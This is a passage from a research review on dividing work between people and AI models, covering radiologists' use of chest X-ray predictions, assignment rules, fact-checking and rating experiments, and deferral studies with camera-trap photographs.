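| Right direction, no stronger than the real evidence | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The actual changes, weighted by their shares, almost cancel out, leaving the radiologists 0.2 points further from the specialists. Ideal updaters would have come about 7.7 points closer, roughly a third of the average distance. The predictions could do harm even though radiologists gave them little weight, because in over a fifth of the readings in the table, anyone who took the prediction at face value would have moved the wrong way.

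A pattern in the raw readings supports this account without relying on a fitted equation. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it made radiologists raise their own probability on average, whereas ideal updaters would have lowered theirs. Under-weighting can't explain a move in the wrong direction. Nor can a habit of reporting the higher of the two probabilities to avoid missing something, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the model was confident that a finding was absent.

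The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence for signal dependence neglect. Because people's stated probabilities often don't match how often they are right, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after converting each radiologist's unassisted reports into the frequencies with which the findings were present. The best explanation was still that radiologists ignore the evidence their own reading shares with the model's prediction, but the weights became 0.60 for the model and 0.64 for their own reading. By these figures, radiologists gave both sources too little weight and hardly favoured their own. The cause of their weak response to the model is also uncertain, since a later fact-checking experiment points mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement.

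The researchers had not registered in advance the part of the analysis that produced these estimates. The calculation also assumes that radiologists' stated probabilities reflect everything they noticed in the X-ray that the model might also have detected. If a radiologist noticed something but didn't reflect it in any of those probabilities, the estimate of how much the model added would be wrong.

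### Does the equation describe other people?

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested the same type of equation on 377 members of the public. Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI system's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The system was right on 76% of the photographs. Participants were right on 62% before seeing its prediction and 66% afterwards, so they too gained much less than they could have.

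However, Grether's equation did not fit the size of their revisions well. It predicts small changes near 0% and 100% and large ones in the middle. Participants who had put the chance at 10% or less, and then learned that the system disagreed, moved from 2.5% to 31.8% on average, while those who had been only slightly on the "under 21" side moved by about 8 points. Half the participants received the system's accuracy rates. A person who took those rates and their own stated probability at face value should have moved from 2.5% to about 7%, or from 45% to about 69%.

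Two other formulas matched these revisions better. In one, people keep their opinion if it already agrees with the verdict, and otherwise move part of the way to the nearest opinion that agrees with it. This fits the finding that when the system confirmed a confident answer, participants changed it by less than one point on average.

The large jumps may have been sensible. People who state a 2.5% chance on a task where they are right 62% of the time are probably far too confident, so they should revise their estimate a lot when the model contradicts them. The task also differed from the radiologists' in ways that could change the pattern. Participants received a verdict instead of a probability, and most radiologists have read thousands of X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding nonlinear terms to their equation made little difference to where radiologists would change their recommendation.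 The equation may therefore be adequate for radiologists who see probabilities, but other people and other forms of advice may need a different one.

### Which radiologists gain

If some radiologists use the model well and others badly, a hospital could show its predictions only to those who benefit. In the experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with the model's help, but it is hard to identify such radiologists beforehand.

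Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied how 140 of the same radiologists assessed 15 findings. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who gained from the model's help. The quality of the model's prediction mattered more. Inaccurate predictions made radiologists perform worse on the findings overall and on half of them individually.

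Yu and colleagues found no clear evidence that weaker radiologists gain more from a model's help. In a simple comparison of radiologists, each extra point of unassisted error went with about 0.36 points of extra improvement. But some radiologists had large unassisted errors only because they were unlucky on a few patients, and their errors would have shrunk with or without the model. When Yu and colleagues removed this effect by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

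In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the data on all 227 radiologists. He converted their probabilities into yes-or-no answers on the 15 findings and found that the model's help raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Both figures are high because most of the findings are rare, so "absent" is usually correct. He also measured how closely each radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a closer match improved more, and among radiologists with an equally close match, the less accurate ones improved more.

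| Difference between two radiologists, other trait equal | Difference in improvement |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more accurate without the model | −0.69 percentage points |
| One standard deviation better match between confidence and accuracy | +0.49 percentage points |

This makes sense, because a radiologist who knows when they are likely to be wrong also knows when to rely on the model. But the result is not robust. The match between confidence and accuracy predicted nothing on its own, and its effect was too small to distinguish from chance in several of Martin's checks, including one with 140 radiologists chosen to resemble the sample of Yu and colleagues. Differences of half a percentage point are also small for a hospital deciding which radiologists to assist.

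Both of these studies reanalyse the original readings, so they can't show whether a new group of radiologists would behave the same way. The experiment with faces used new participants, but they weren't radiologists. The prostate study described earlier offers some independent support, since its eight radiologists also moved too little toward a model more accurate than they were.

### Choosing between the model, the radiologist and both

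Even if a hospital can't pick the right radiologists, it can pick the right X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a rule that looks at the model's prediction and sends each case to the model alone, an unassisted radiologist or an assisted radiologist. Learning to defer normally considers only the first two. For each possible prediction, the rule chooses the option with the lowest total cost:

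total cost = m · V + C

V is the expected loss from wrong decisions, where a missed finding counts as 1 and an unnecessary follow-up counts as about half, in line with the radiologists' own recommendations. *m* is the dollar cost of a missed finding. C is the cost of the radiologist's time. Agarwal and colleagues set it at $10 per case with or without the model's help, because the help saved no time. The model's own decisions cost nothing.

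An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose the three options produce these losses per 100 X-rays:

| Who decides | Cost of time per X-ray | Loss when the model says nearly 0% | Loss when the model says about 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $0 | 3 | 25 |
| Unassisted radiologist | $10 | 7 | 18 |
| Assisted radiologist | $10 | 5 | 20 |

When the prediction is near 0%, the model decides because it makes the best decisions and costs the least. Its prediction helps the radiologist here, but the hospital does better using the model alone. When the prediction is about 40%, using the unassisted radiologist instead of the model prevents the equivalent of seven missed findings per 100 X-rays and costs $1,000, which is worthwhile if a missed finding costs more than about $143. The assisted radiologist costs the same as the unassisted one but makes more mistakes, so the rule never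 chooses that option.

The real results for airspace opacity followed this pattern. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the model should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over more of the cases where the model is unsure. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the model's prediction. This rule leads to better decisions than having a radiologist read every case alone, and it saves $4.90 per case because 49% of cases no longer need a radiologist.

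The rule would be very different for ideal updaters. It would never hide the prediction from them, because extra information could only help them. As the cost of a missed finding rose above $100, the rule would send more cases to radiologists with the model's help. At $10,000 per missed finding, the model alone would still decide 21% of cases, because the ideal updater would always reach the same decision as the model in those cases. The only reason to have radiologists read some cases without the prediction is therefore that they make mistakes when using it, and training that corrected those mistakes would remove that reason.

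Agarwal and colleagues measured the losses directly from the radiologists' decisions, without using Grether's equation, so the rule for real radiologists would hold even if the researchers' explanation of the mistakes were wrong.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's four authors, has since argued more generally for a clear separation between the roles of AI systems and radiologists. He made the argument in a *Radiology* editorial with the physician-scientist Eric Topol (RSNA, 2025).

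### How far the rule applies

The 51% figure comes from one model and one group of radiologists. A hospital with a more accurate model than the 2019 version of CheXpert would probably leave more cases to the model. Better predictions might also make the assisted radiologist the best choice more often, although radiologists who double-count shared evidence could still make mistakes. The experiment gave radiologists no feedback on their readings, so it can't show whether they would learn to use the model better after months of working with it.

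The specialists' verdicts add another uncertainty. If the five specialists tend to make the same mistake as the model, such as seeing disease in a certain kind of shadow, the rule counts the model as correct when it agrees with them and assigns it too many cases. The rule would assign the model too few cases if the specialists shared a mistake with the participating radiologists.

The rule also applies to only one finding at a time. That suits a patient whose doctor wants to know about one particular problem, but an ordinary chest X-ray report covers many findings. If a radiologist has to look at the image for one of them, much of the time saved by letting the model decide the others is lost. If the model could decide 49% of cases for each of two unrelated findings, it could decide both in only 24% of patients, and the hospital would save about $2.40 per patient instead of $4.90. The saving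 would shrink further with more findings.

No radiologist has worked under this rule. Agarwal and colleagues calculated its results from readings in which radiologists saw X-rays with or without a prediction at random, so they couldn't infer anything when a prediction was missing. Under the rule, they could infer that the missing prediction was uncertain, which is part of what the hospital meant to hide. Knowing this might change how carefully they look or how readily they report a finding.

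## Experiments that compare advice and assignment on the same task

Few researchers have had people work under an assignment rule. Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis divided the work between people and the model in advance.

On average, people working with a model performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but the result depended heavily on which was better. Where the model was better, its help raised people's performance 0.74 standard deviations above their unassisted level, but they still performed 0.54 below the model alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46.

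A person who can't tell good advice from bad ends up with accuracy between their own and the model's, as people did when the model was stronger. When people were stronger, they must have chosen with some skill, because adopting a weaker model's answers at random would have made them less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves on it. But the 0.46 may be too high, because they found signs of publication bias in favour of successful results when comparing the combination with the unassisted person, which is the relevant comparison when people are stronger.

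In the three experiments that divided the work beforehand, people and the model together did 0.22 standard deviations better than whichever did better alone. The 95% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large gain or a loss bigger than the overall average. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence about advice, and it can't show whether assignment would have done better on the same tasks.

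### A curve that describes the assisted person

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky directly compared advice and assignment on a fact-checking task. They aimed to predict how well an arrangement would work before trying it on people. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the radiology experiment.

Their method needs one measured curve. Let x be a calibrated probability that a statement is true. The curve is:

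V(x) = the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly

If nobody looks at the statement and the organisation accepts the likelier answer, it is right with probability x when that answer is "true" and 1 − x when it is "false". The model alone is therefore right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. The organisation should leave the statement to the model when:

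V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

On 100 statements that the model rates 81% likely to be true, the model alone gets 81 right. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people who see that rating get 79 right, so asking them results in two fewer correct answers. On 100 statements that the model rates 50% likely to be true, the model alone does no better than a coin toss, while people get 62 right.

An ideal updater would never do worse than the model alone, because the model's probability is part of their evidence. If V(x) falls below max(x, 1 − x), people are giving the model too little weight relative to their own opinion.

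The shape of the curve also determines what to show people on the statements they keep. An organisation could show them the model's exact probability or a vaguer message that covers several values. Suppose the model gives 42 statements a 24% probability of being true and another 58 a probability of 81%. About 57 of the 100 are true, so an honest vague message would give 57% for all of them. The curve predicts that people would get 64 of the 100 right if they saw 57%, and about 76 right if they saw the exact probabilities (73% of the 42 and 79% of the 58).

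Exact probabilities work best here because V is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. With a convex V, replacing a vague message with exact ones can't reduce accuracy, so full disclosure is the best policy on every statement that people decide. An ideal updater with independent evidence has a convex V because they could always ignore the extra detail. V could bend downward instead if confident predictions made people stop checking, and a vaguer message that kept them checking might then be better.

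All of this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x. People who see 70% must do equally well whether that is the model's exact prediction or the average of a group with half its statements at 50% and half at 90%. The assumption fails if the person's evidence overlaps too much with the model's. Suppose a person has exactly the same evidence as the model, and x is 50%. If the model's prediction is 50% for every statement, the person is right half the time. If the model correctly predicts 100% for half the statements and 0% for the rest, and the organisation reveals only the average, the person is right every time.

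Learning to defer makes a stronger assumption, that a person's answer doesn't depend on which other cases the rule defers. Agarwal and colleagues let the answer depend on the other deferred cases through x, because sending people a different set of statements changes the share that are true, and people can take that share into account.

### Five arrangements for fact-checking

In July 2024, each of 1,501 adults in the United States judged 30 statements written from Wikipedia articles. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that a statement was true and could follow a link to a Google search, though GPT-4o itself had no internet access. They then gave their own probability with a slider. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning another $20. They saw the right answer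 after every statement.

Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and they would have scored 73.3% by copying GPT-4o. However, the differences were large at some levels of GPT-4o's probability. Participants did better than GPT-4o when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. A statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that V was convex.

In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each arrangement, in random order. The table gives the accuracy predicted from the July data, the accuracy measured in September, and the average time people spent per statement, counting statements the model decided as zero.

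| Arrangement | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted person | The overall share of true statements (65%) | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 s |
| Advice on every statement | GPT-4o's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
| "Stoplight" advice on every statement | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 s |
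| Assignment | On deferred statements, only the share of them that were true (57%) | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 s |
| Assignment with advice | On deferred statements, GPT-4o's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 s |

Under both forms of assignment, GPT-4o decided the statements it was confident about. Participants never saw those statements, and Agarwal and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's accuracy on them from its calibrated probabilities.

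Assignment was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than advice and took 64% less of people's time. It also achieved complementarity, since its accuracy of 74.7% was higher than the 73.3% that GPT-4o scored alone. Advice made people more accurate than they were without help, but it did not achieve complementarity because they still scored a percentage point below the model.

Once the model had taken the confident cases, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The gain was small because V is nearly flat over the deferred range, so people do about as well when they see 45% as when they see 57%. When people decided every statement, seeing the exact probability raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Most of that gain came from statements on which GPT-4o was confident, which assignment gives to the model. An organisation that requires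 a human decision in every case should therefore show the advice, and a coarse three-level version works about as well as an exact one.

All five predictions came within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. The error in the prediction for advice isn't evidence against the theory, because the September test repeated the July arrangement with new people, who also worked faster. The error for unassisted people is more informative, because Agarwal and colleagues had assumed that people who know only that 65% of all statements are true would do as well as people judging statements that GPT-4o gives exactly a 65% chance of being true. The unassisted people did better, probably because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also somewhat easier for people. As a result, the predicted benefit of advice without automation was 6.2 points, but the measured benefit was about 3.5.

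The experiment also shows when people's unassisted accuracy is a good guide to their accuracy with advice. From records of unassisted work, Agarwal and colleagues would have predicted accuracies of 61%, 64% and 74% on the three groups of statements in the stoplight arrangement. With the advice, participants got 73% right in the "likely false" group and 78% in the "likely true" group. For the uncertain group, which assignment sends to people, the prediction is 64% from both the records and the curve. Learning to defer trains on unassisted answers, which would have done little harm here because the model's advice hardly changed people's accuracy on the cases they received.

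More elaborate ways of combining the two would have gained little. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula that combined GPT-4o's probability with the participant's final probability and chose the likelier answer. It scored 75.3%, 0.4 points more than assignment with advice.

### Effort and overconfidence

People may add little to a confident prediction partly because the model's help reduces their own effort, an effect called *effort crowd-out*. Participants in the July experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when it gave it a 50% chance. In September, participants reported using an outside source for 69% of statements without advice and 63% with it.

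The lost effort did limited harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have reached the right answer from their own evidence if they had ignored GPT-4o. Advice lowered this rate by 2.7 percentage points on statements to which GPT-4o gave a probability below 25%, but by only 0.1 points across all statements.

Overconfidence mattered much more. People can stay too close to their own opinion because they underweight the model's evidence or overweight their own. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues used the unassisted answers to estimate how informative people's own evidence was at each level of effort. They then inferred from the answers given with advice how participants had combined that evidence with GPT-4o's probability. An ideal updater would have been 2.2 points more accurate than the participants. Correcting only the excess weight on their own evidence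 would have improved participants' accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting only the weight on GPT-4o's would have improved it by 0.1.

The raw answers also show overconfidence. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true.

The radiology experiment instead suggested too little weight on the model. The table compares the estimates of the two weights in the updating equation. An ideal updater with separate evidence would have a weight of 1 in both columns.

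| | Weight on the model's evidence | Weight on one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, using their stated probabilities | 0.26 | about 0.9 |
| Radiologists, after converting these to actual frequencies | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Fact-checking participants | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The converted figures are the fairer comparison, because the fact-checking analysis also rescales people's own evidence to match actual frequencies. In every row, people give the model less weight than their own evidence, which is automation neglect as defined earlier. But the fact-checkers gave the model nearly the weight it deserved and their own evidence far too much, while the radiologists gave both too little.

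Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The US national security professionals who largely ignored an algorithm's forecasts fit this explanation. The explanation is still a guess, because the two experiments differed in much more than who took part. The fact-checking analysis also was not registered in advance and assumes that all participants combined evidence in the same way.

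If the guess is right, the two groups need different training. Telling lay fact-checkers to trust the model more would help little. They would gain more from learning how often they are wrong when they feel certain. Seeing the right answer after each statement did not correct this overconfidence within one session.

The two experiments also had different results on deferred cases. The best rule for radiologists mostly hid the model's prediction on these cases, while showing it to the fact-checkers did no harm. Radiologists double-counted the evidence they shared with the model, and a likely reason for the difference is that the fact-checkers shared much less evidence with it. The fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not, and the correlation between their unassisted probabilities and GPT-4o's was only 0.20 on false statements and 0.13 on true ones.

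### The same calculation with a stronger model

GPT-4o is now an old model. Because V describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could keep the July curve, replace GPT-4o's probabilities with a newer model's, and recalculate the results without another experiment. They did this for 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, which could search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
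|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Advice on every statement | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Assignment with advice | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, the best form of assignment scores more than two points higher than the model alone. With Sol, the gain is less than half a point, although people still decide roughly one statement in seven. Most of those statements are near the edge of the range deferred to people, where people are barely better than the model. Giving people advice on every statement works less well as the model improves. With Sol, it scores 3.4 points lower than the model alone, because people overrule a model that is usually right.

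The calculation assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, but their trust in the newer model could well differ. A more serious problem is that Sol would give that probability to different statements. When GPT-4o gave 50%, it often lacked a fact that a participant could look up. If Sol still gives 50% after searching the web, a participant with a Google link is much less likely to settle the question. The curve's figure of 62% and the estimated benefit of involving people would then both be too high.

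Errors in the database also make Sol look worse than it is. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, and judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous for 12. If that proportion holds for all such disagreements, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and people have even less to correct. Sol had to state its probabilities in words, which made them coarser. Asking GPT-4o for probabilities in words had lowered its accuracy from 73.3% to 67.5%.

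### Raters who check the output of AI systems

AI companies employ human raters to check what their models write, and a model can now do much of this checking itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how to combine human raters with an AI checker. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and built a checker that searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The checker did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common rating.

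The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Jain and colleagues then gave people the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The raters' majority vote was right on 71.3% of these and the checker on 60.5%, so dividing the sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose 62% because it was among the cutoffs that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

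They next asked whether the checker could help people with the sentences it had deferred. One group of raters worked without help, and nine other groups each used a different display. The ten groups averaged 72 raters each. Only one display significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. That display showed the checker's search results and the passages the checker had selected as evidence, but not its reasoning or ratings. Individual accuracy was 69.3% without help and 73.3% with this display.

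The table shows how the evidence display affected individual raters, depending on whether the checker's own hidden rating was right.

| | No help | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Checker right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Checker wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

When raters saw the checker's reasoning and ratings as well, they were right on about 86% of the sentences it got right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters on those it got wrong. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Evidence gives people something to check, like the annotations that helped doctors find bleeding on CT scans, and it doesn't steer them toward an answer.

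The divided system reached 91.3% with a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence, two points more than with unassisted raters. Some of this gain may come from practice, because many of the assisted raters could have taken part in the earlier rounds. The four-point improvement between groups that worked at the same time is a fairer measure. It applies to 280 of 1,918 sentences, so it adds about 0.6 points overall.

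Practice changed the results in a third round. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and dividing the sentences between raters and the model gave 90.3% with no assistance to the raters. The evidence display no longer helped significantly. Showing the checker's full reasoning, ratings and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate on deferred sentences. A display that helps new staff may therefore need to be removed once they have experience.

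Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods on a much wider range of questions and gained almost nothing. Their questions came from nine existing tests of factual knowledge, reading, science and the ability to spot deception. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 online participants supplied the human answers. On 952 test questions, the model was right on 68.9% and the participants' majority vote on 49.9%. The best division by confidence was right on 69.3%, or about four more questions than the model alone. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect.

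On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so a rule that assigned exactly those questions to people would have been about 78% accurate. Xu and colleagues' rules could not find them, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

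Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on the questions where the model was least confident. They showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 such questions, participants' average accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. Participants had mostly learned to copy the model. They improved by 17.4 points where it was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

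In another version, GPT-5-mini split each question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This helped on reading and web-search questions but not on deception. For example, when given a conversation in which an AI system might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model wrote sub-questions about gardening, so people were never asked to judge whether the system was being deceptive.

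The two studies differ most in who was better at the deferred cases. Jain and colleagues' raters beat the checker on those cases by 11 points, while Xu and colleagues' participants trailed the model by 9 points. Rejection by confidence can thus hand people cases that the model handles better, a weakness that learning to defer was meant to fix.

### What these designs leave untested

None of these experiments tested a rule trained by learning to defer. Every rule relied on the model's probability or confidence, in some versions alongside the person's stated confidence. Agarwal and colleagues' rule also accounted for people's accuracy, but only as an average at each probability the model gave. If GPT-4o gave 50% to a statement about a football match and to one about chemistry, the rule treated them alike, even if people could easily look up only one of them. Nobody has measured how much better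 a rule that distinguished such cases would perform.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how people work under a rule for long periods. In the two rater studies, the people who gave unassisted answers judged the whole range of cases, and the researchers divided the cases afterwards. The fact-checkers received only deferred statements, but just eight at a time before the arrangement changed. Someone who spends months only on cases that are hard for a model might slow down, become discouraged or get better at them.

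The participants in these experiments were all online, and none had the kind of contextual information a doctor gets from talking to a patient. A model with web access could find anything they could find by searching. Professionals with information of their own might contribute more under either arrangement.

Most studies of advice also gave people little chance to learn when to follow it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included feedback. With feedback, the person and model together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without it they did 0.17 worse, but this difference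 could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in studies that explained the model's answers, where the pair did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without.

Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations, because none of the papers compared groups with and without feedback. The fact-checking experiment is some reason for caution, since its participants saw the right answer every time and still did worse with advice than GPT-4o did alone. But they had less than an hour to learn. A fair comparison would give people feedback for weeks under both arrangements and measure whether advice eventually produces results as good as assignment does.

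## How people behave when cases are divided

When a hospital divides X-rays between a radiologist and a model, the radiologist's work changes, but learning to defer assumes that they will read deferred X-rays just as they read X-rays before. They may know that the model has deferred an image. The images they receive may be harder, and a different share of them may show disease. Each image may take more effort, and the radiologist loses practice on the kinds of image the model handles. Any of these changes could affect accuracy, but researchers have tested only some of them.

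### Telling people that the model has deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of the message itself. The photographs came from camera traps in the Serengeti, which take a picture when something moves nearby. Most show no animals, and conservationists want to discard those. A model sorted the photographs it was confident about and deferred the rest, about 1%, to people.

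The researchers asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 deferred photographs contained an animal. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no information about the model, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose photographs so that the model was right on half of them, and they did not tell participants that it had deferred all 80.

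| Shown with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| Only that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| Only the model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The photographs were randomly assigned to the four conditions, so the 3.5-point gain from the deferral note is a real change in how people answered. Bondi and colleagues think the note made participants expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they didn't record how long people took. The note may instead have made people more willing to report an animal they could barely see.

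Seeing the model's prediction raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. Without seeing the prediction, participants already agreed with the model on about 70% of the photographs it got right, so few of their answers could improve. They agreed with it on only 45% of those it got wrong, so more of their answers could change from right to wrong.

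The overall harm depends on how often the model is right. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, not 50%. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing its predictions on all of these photographs would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points, and would help only if the model were right on more than 63% of them.

The deferral note also seems to protect people from bad predictions. On photographs the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In the other three conditions, including the one with both the prediction and the note, they were right about half the time. An interface that Xu and colleagues built for questions split into parts also combines the two, highlighting the parts the model is unsure about in orange and showing its tentative answer beside them. In the Serengeti experiment, participants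 who saw both the prediction and the note were about three points less accurate than those who saw the note alone.

A second experiment found no effect of the message. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 people to sort distorted images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "boat". Their system predicted how likely people were to classify each image correctly, and passed the image to a person if that likelihood exceeded the model's confidence in its own answer. Each participant classified 20 images.

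| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Confidence in own ability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred images, told about the deferral | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Deferred images, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Images drawn at random | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The difference between the two deferral groups could easily be due to chance. The two experiments may disagree because Hemmer and colleagues' participants found the deferred images fairly easy, so concentrating harder could help them less than it could help Bondi and colleagues' participants, who were close to guessing. Bondi and colleagues' participants also saw the note on only some photographs, which may have drawn attention to it. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for every data set or level of expertise, although the note also helped the two Serengeti specialists who took their test.

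### The mix of cases

Deferred cases can be harder or easier for people than other cases, depending on how they are chosen. In Bondi and colleagues' Serengeti study, they were harder. Participants were right on 58.4% of the deferred photographs, while individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of a broader set. The rule deferred photographs when the model's score fell within a certain range, and photographs that confuse a model often confuse people too. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, the rule was designed to select images that people were likely to get right, and people did 17 points better on deferred images than on random ones.

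Their rule also achieved complementarity. Dividing the images raised overall accuracy to 80.0%, from 75.8% for the model alone. The model was right on 60% of the deferred images, much less often than the participants. These figures imply that people received about 17% of the images.

Neither comparison shows that people's accuracy on a given image changes when the images around it change, because the deferred and ordinary images were not the same. A proper test would show the same image to some people among ordinary images and to others among deferred ones. Hemmer and colleagues could have done a rough version by comparing their participants' accuracy on the deferred images with that of 145 online workers who had already labelled those images in an ordinary mix, but they did not make that comparison.

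They attribute part of the higher accuracy to participants' greater confidence in their own ability. However, they measured this confidence after the task, so people who had received easier images may have become more confident because they noticed they were doing well.

Two experiments described earlier come closer to testing the effect of the mix of cases, and their results differ. Agarwal and colleagues used judgments from people who had judged every kind of statement to predict the accuracy of assignment, and the prediction was almost exact. This suggests that the mix mattered little for their fact-checkers. In Pesenti and colleagues' experiment, the mix did affect accuracy.

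### The share of positive cases

Deferral can also change how often the cases people review contain what they are looking for. Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as checking luggage for weapons, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the *prevalence effect*. When targets become more common, people miss a smaller share but raise more false alarms.

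How much deferral changes the mix of cases people see depends on the rule for deferring. About 3 in 10 ordinary Serengeti photographs contain an animal, compared with 603 of the 1,297 (46%) that the model deferred. The chest X-ray methods that Pesenti and colleagues trained could raise the share of the rarer class from 3.2% to between 12% and 15% of deferred images, if that class was as common in the images they sorted as in the training images. ChestLink, the cautious tool in the Danish study, would have changed the mix much less, with abnormal X-rays making up 72% of all X-rays and 78% of the deferred ones.

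Someone who assumes that animals are as common in the deferred Serengeti photographs as they ordinarily are should roughly double the odds that an animal is present. This raises an estimated 40% chance to about 57%, which changes the best answer from "empty" to "animal". The correction is too large if the person's first estimate already reflects whatever made the model unsure.

The prevalence effect is well known from visual search, but neither deferral experiment tested it. Half of the photographs in Bondi and colleagues' test contained animals, and Hemmer and colleagues used 16 equally common categories. A hospital could reduce the effect by telling radiologists what share of deferred images show disease, as Agarwal and colleagues told their fact-checkers what share of deferred statements were true.

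### Workload, effort and practice

If deferred cases take longer than average, deferral saves less time than the drop in cases suggests. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people need about one second for an easy photograph and five to ten for a difficult one. If a model deferred 1% of 109,000 photographs a month, people would have roughly 1,000 left to review. At those speeds, their work would fall from about 32 hours to between one and a half and three, or 4% to 8% of the original time. An organisation that set γ, the penalty for a deferral, from the average time per photograph would set it five to ten times too low.

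Nobody has shown whether a long run of difficult cases makes people tired or careless. The fact-checkers spent the most time on statements the model was unsure about, but they worked only for short periods. Participants in Hemmer and colleagues' study were more satisfied when they received deferred images, but people tended to get those images right. People who received mostly Serengeti photographs that they could classify little better than by guessing might be less satisfied.

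Concerns about wider effects on staff are based on argument and interviews. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, used a literature review and interviews to identify new sources of tension when an AI system assigns work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that current AI systems that assign work ignore the welfare of the people who receive it and the long-term effects on society.

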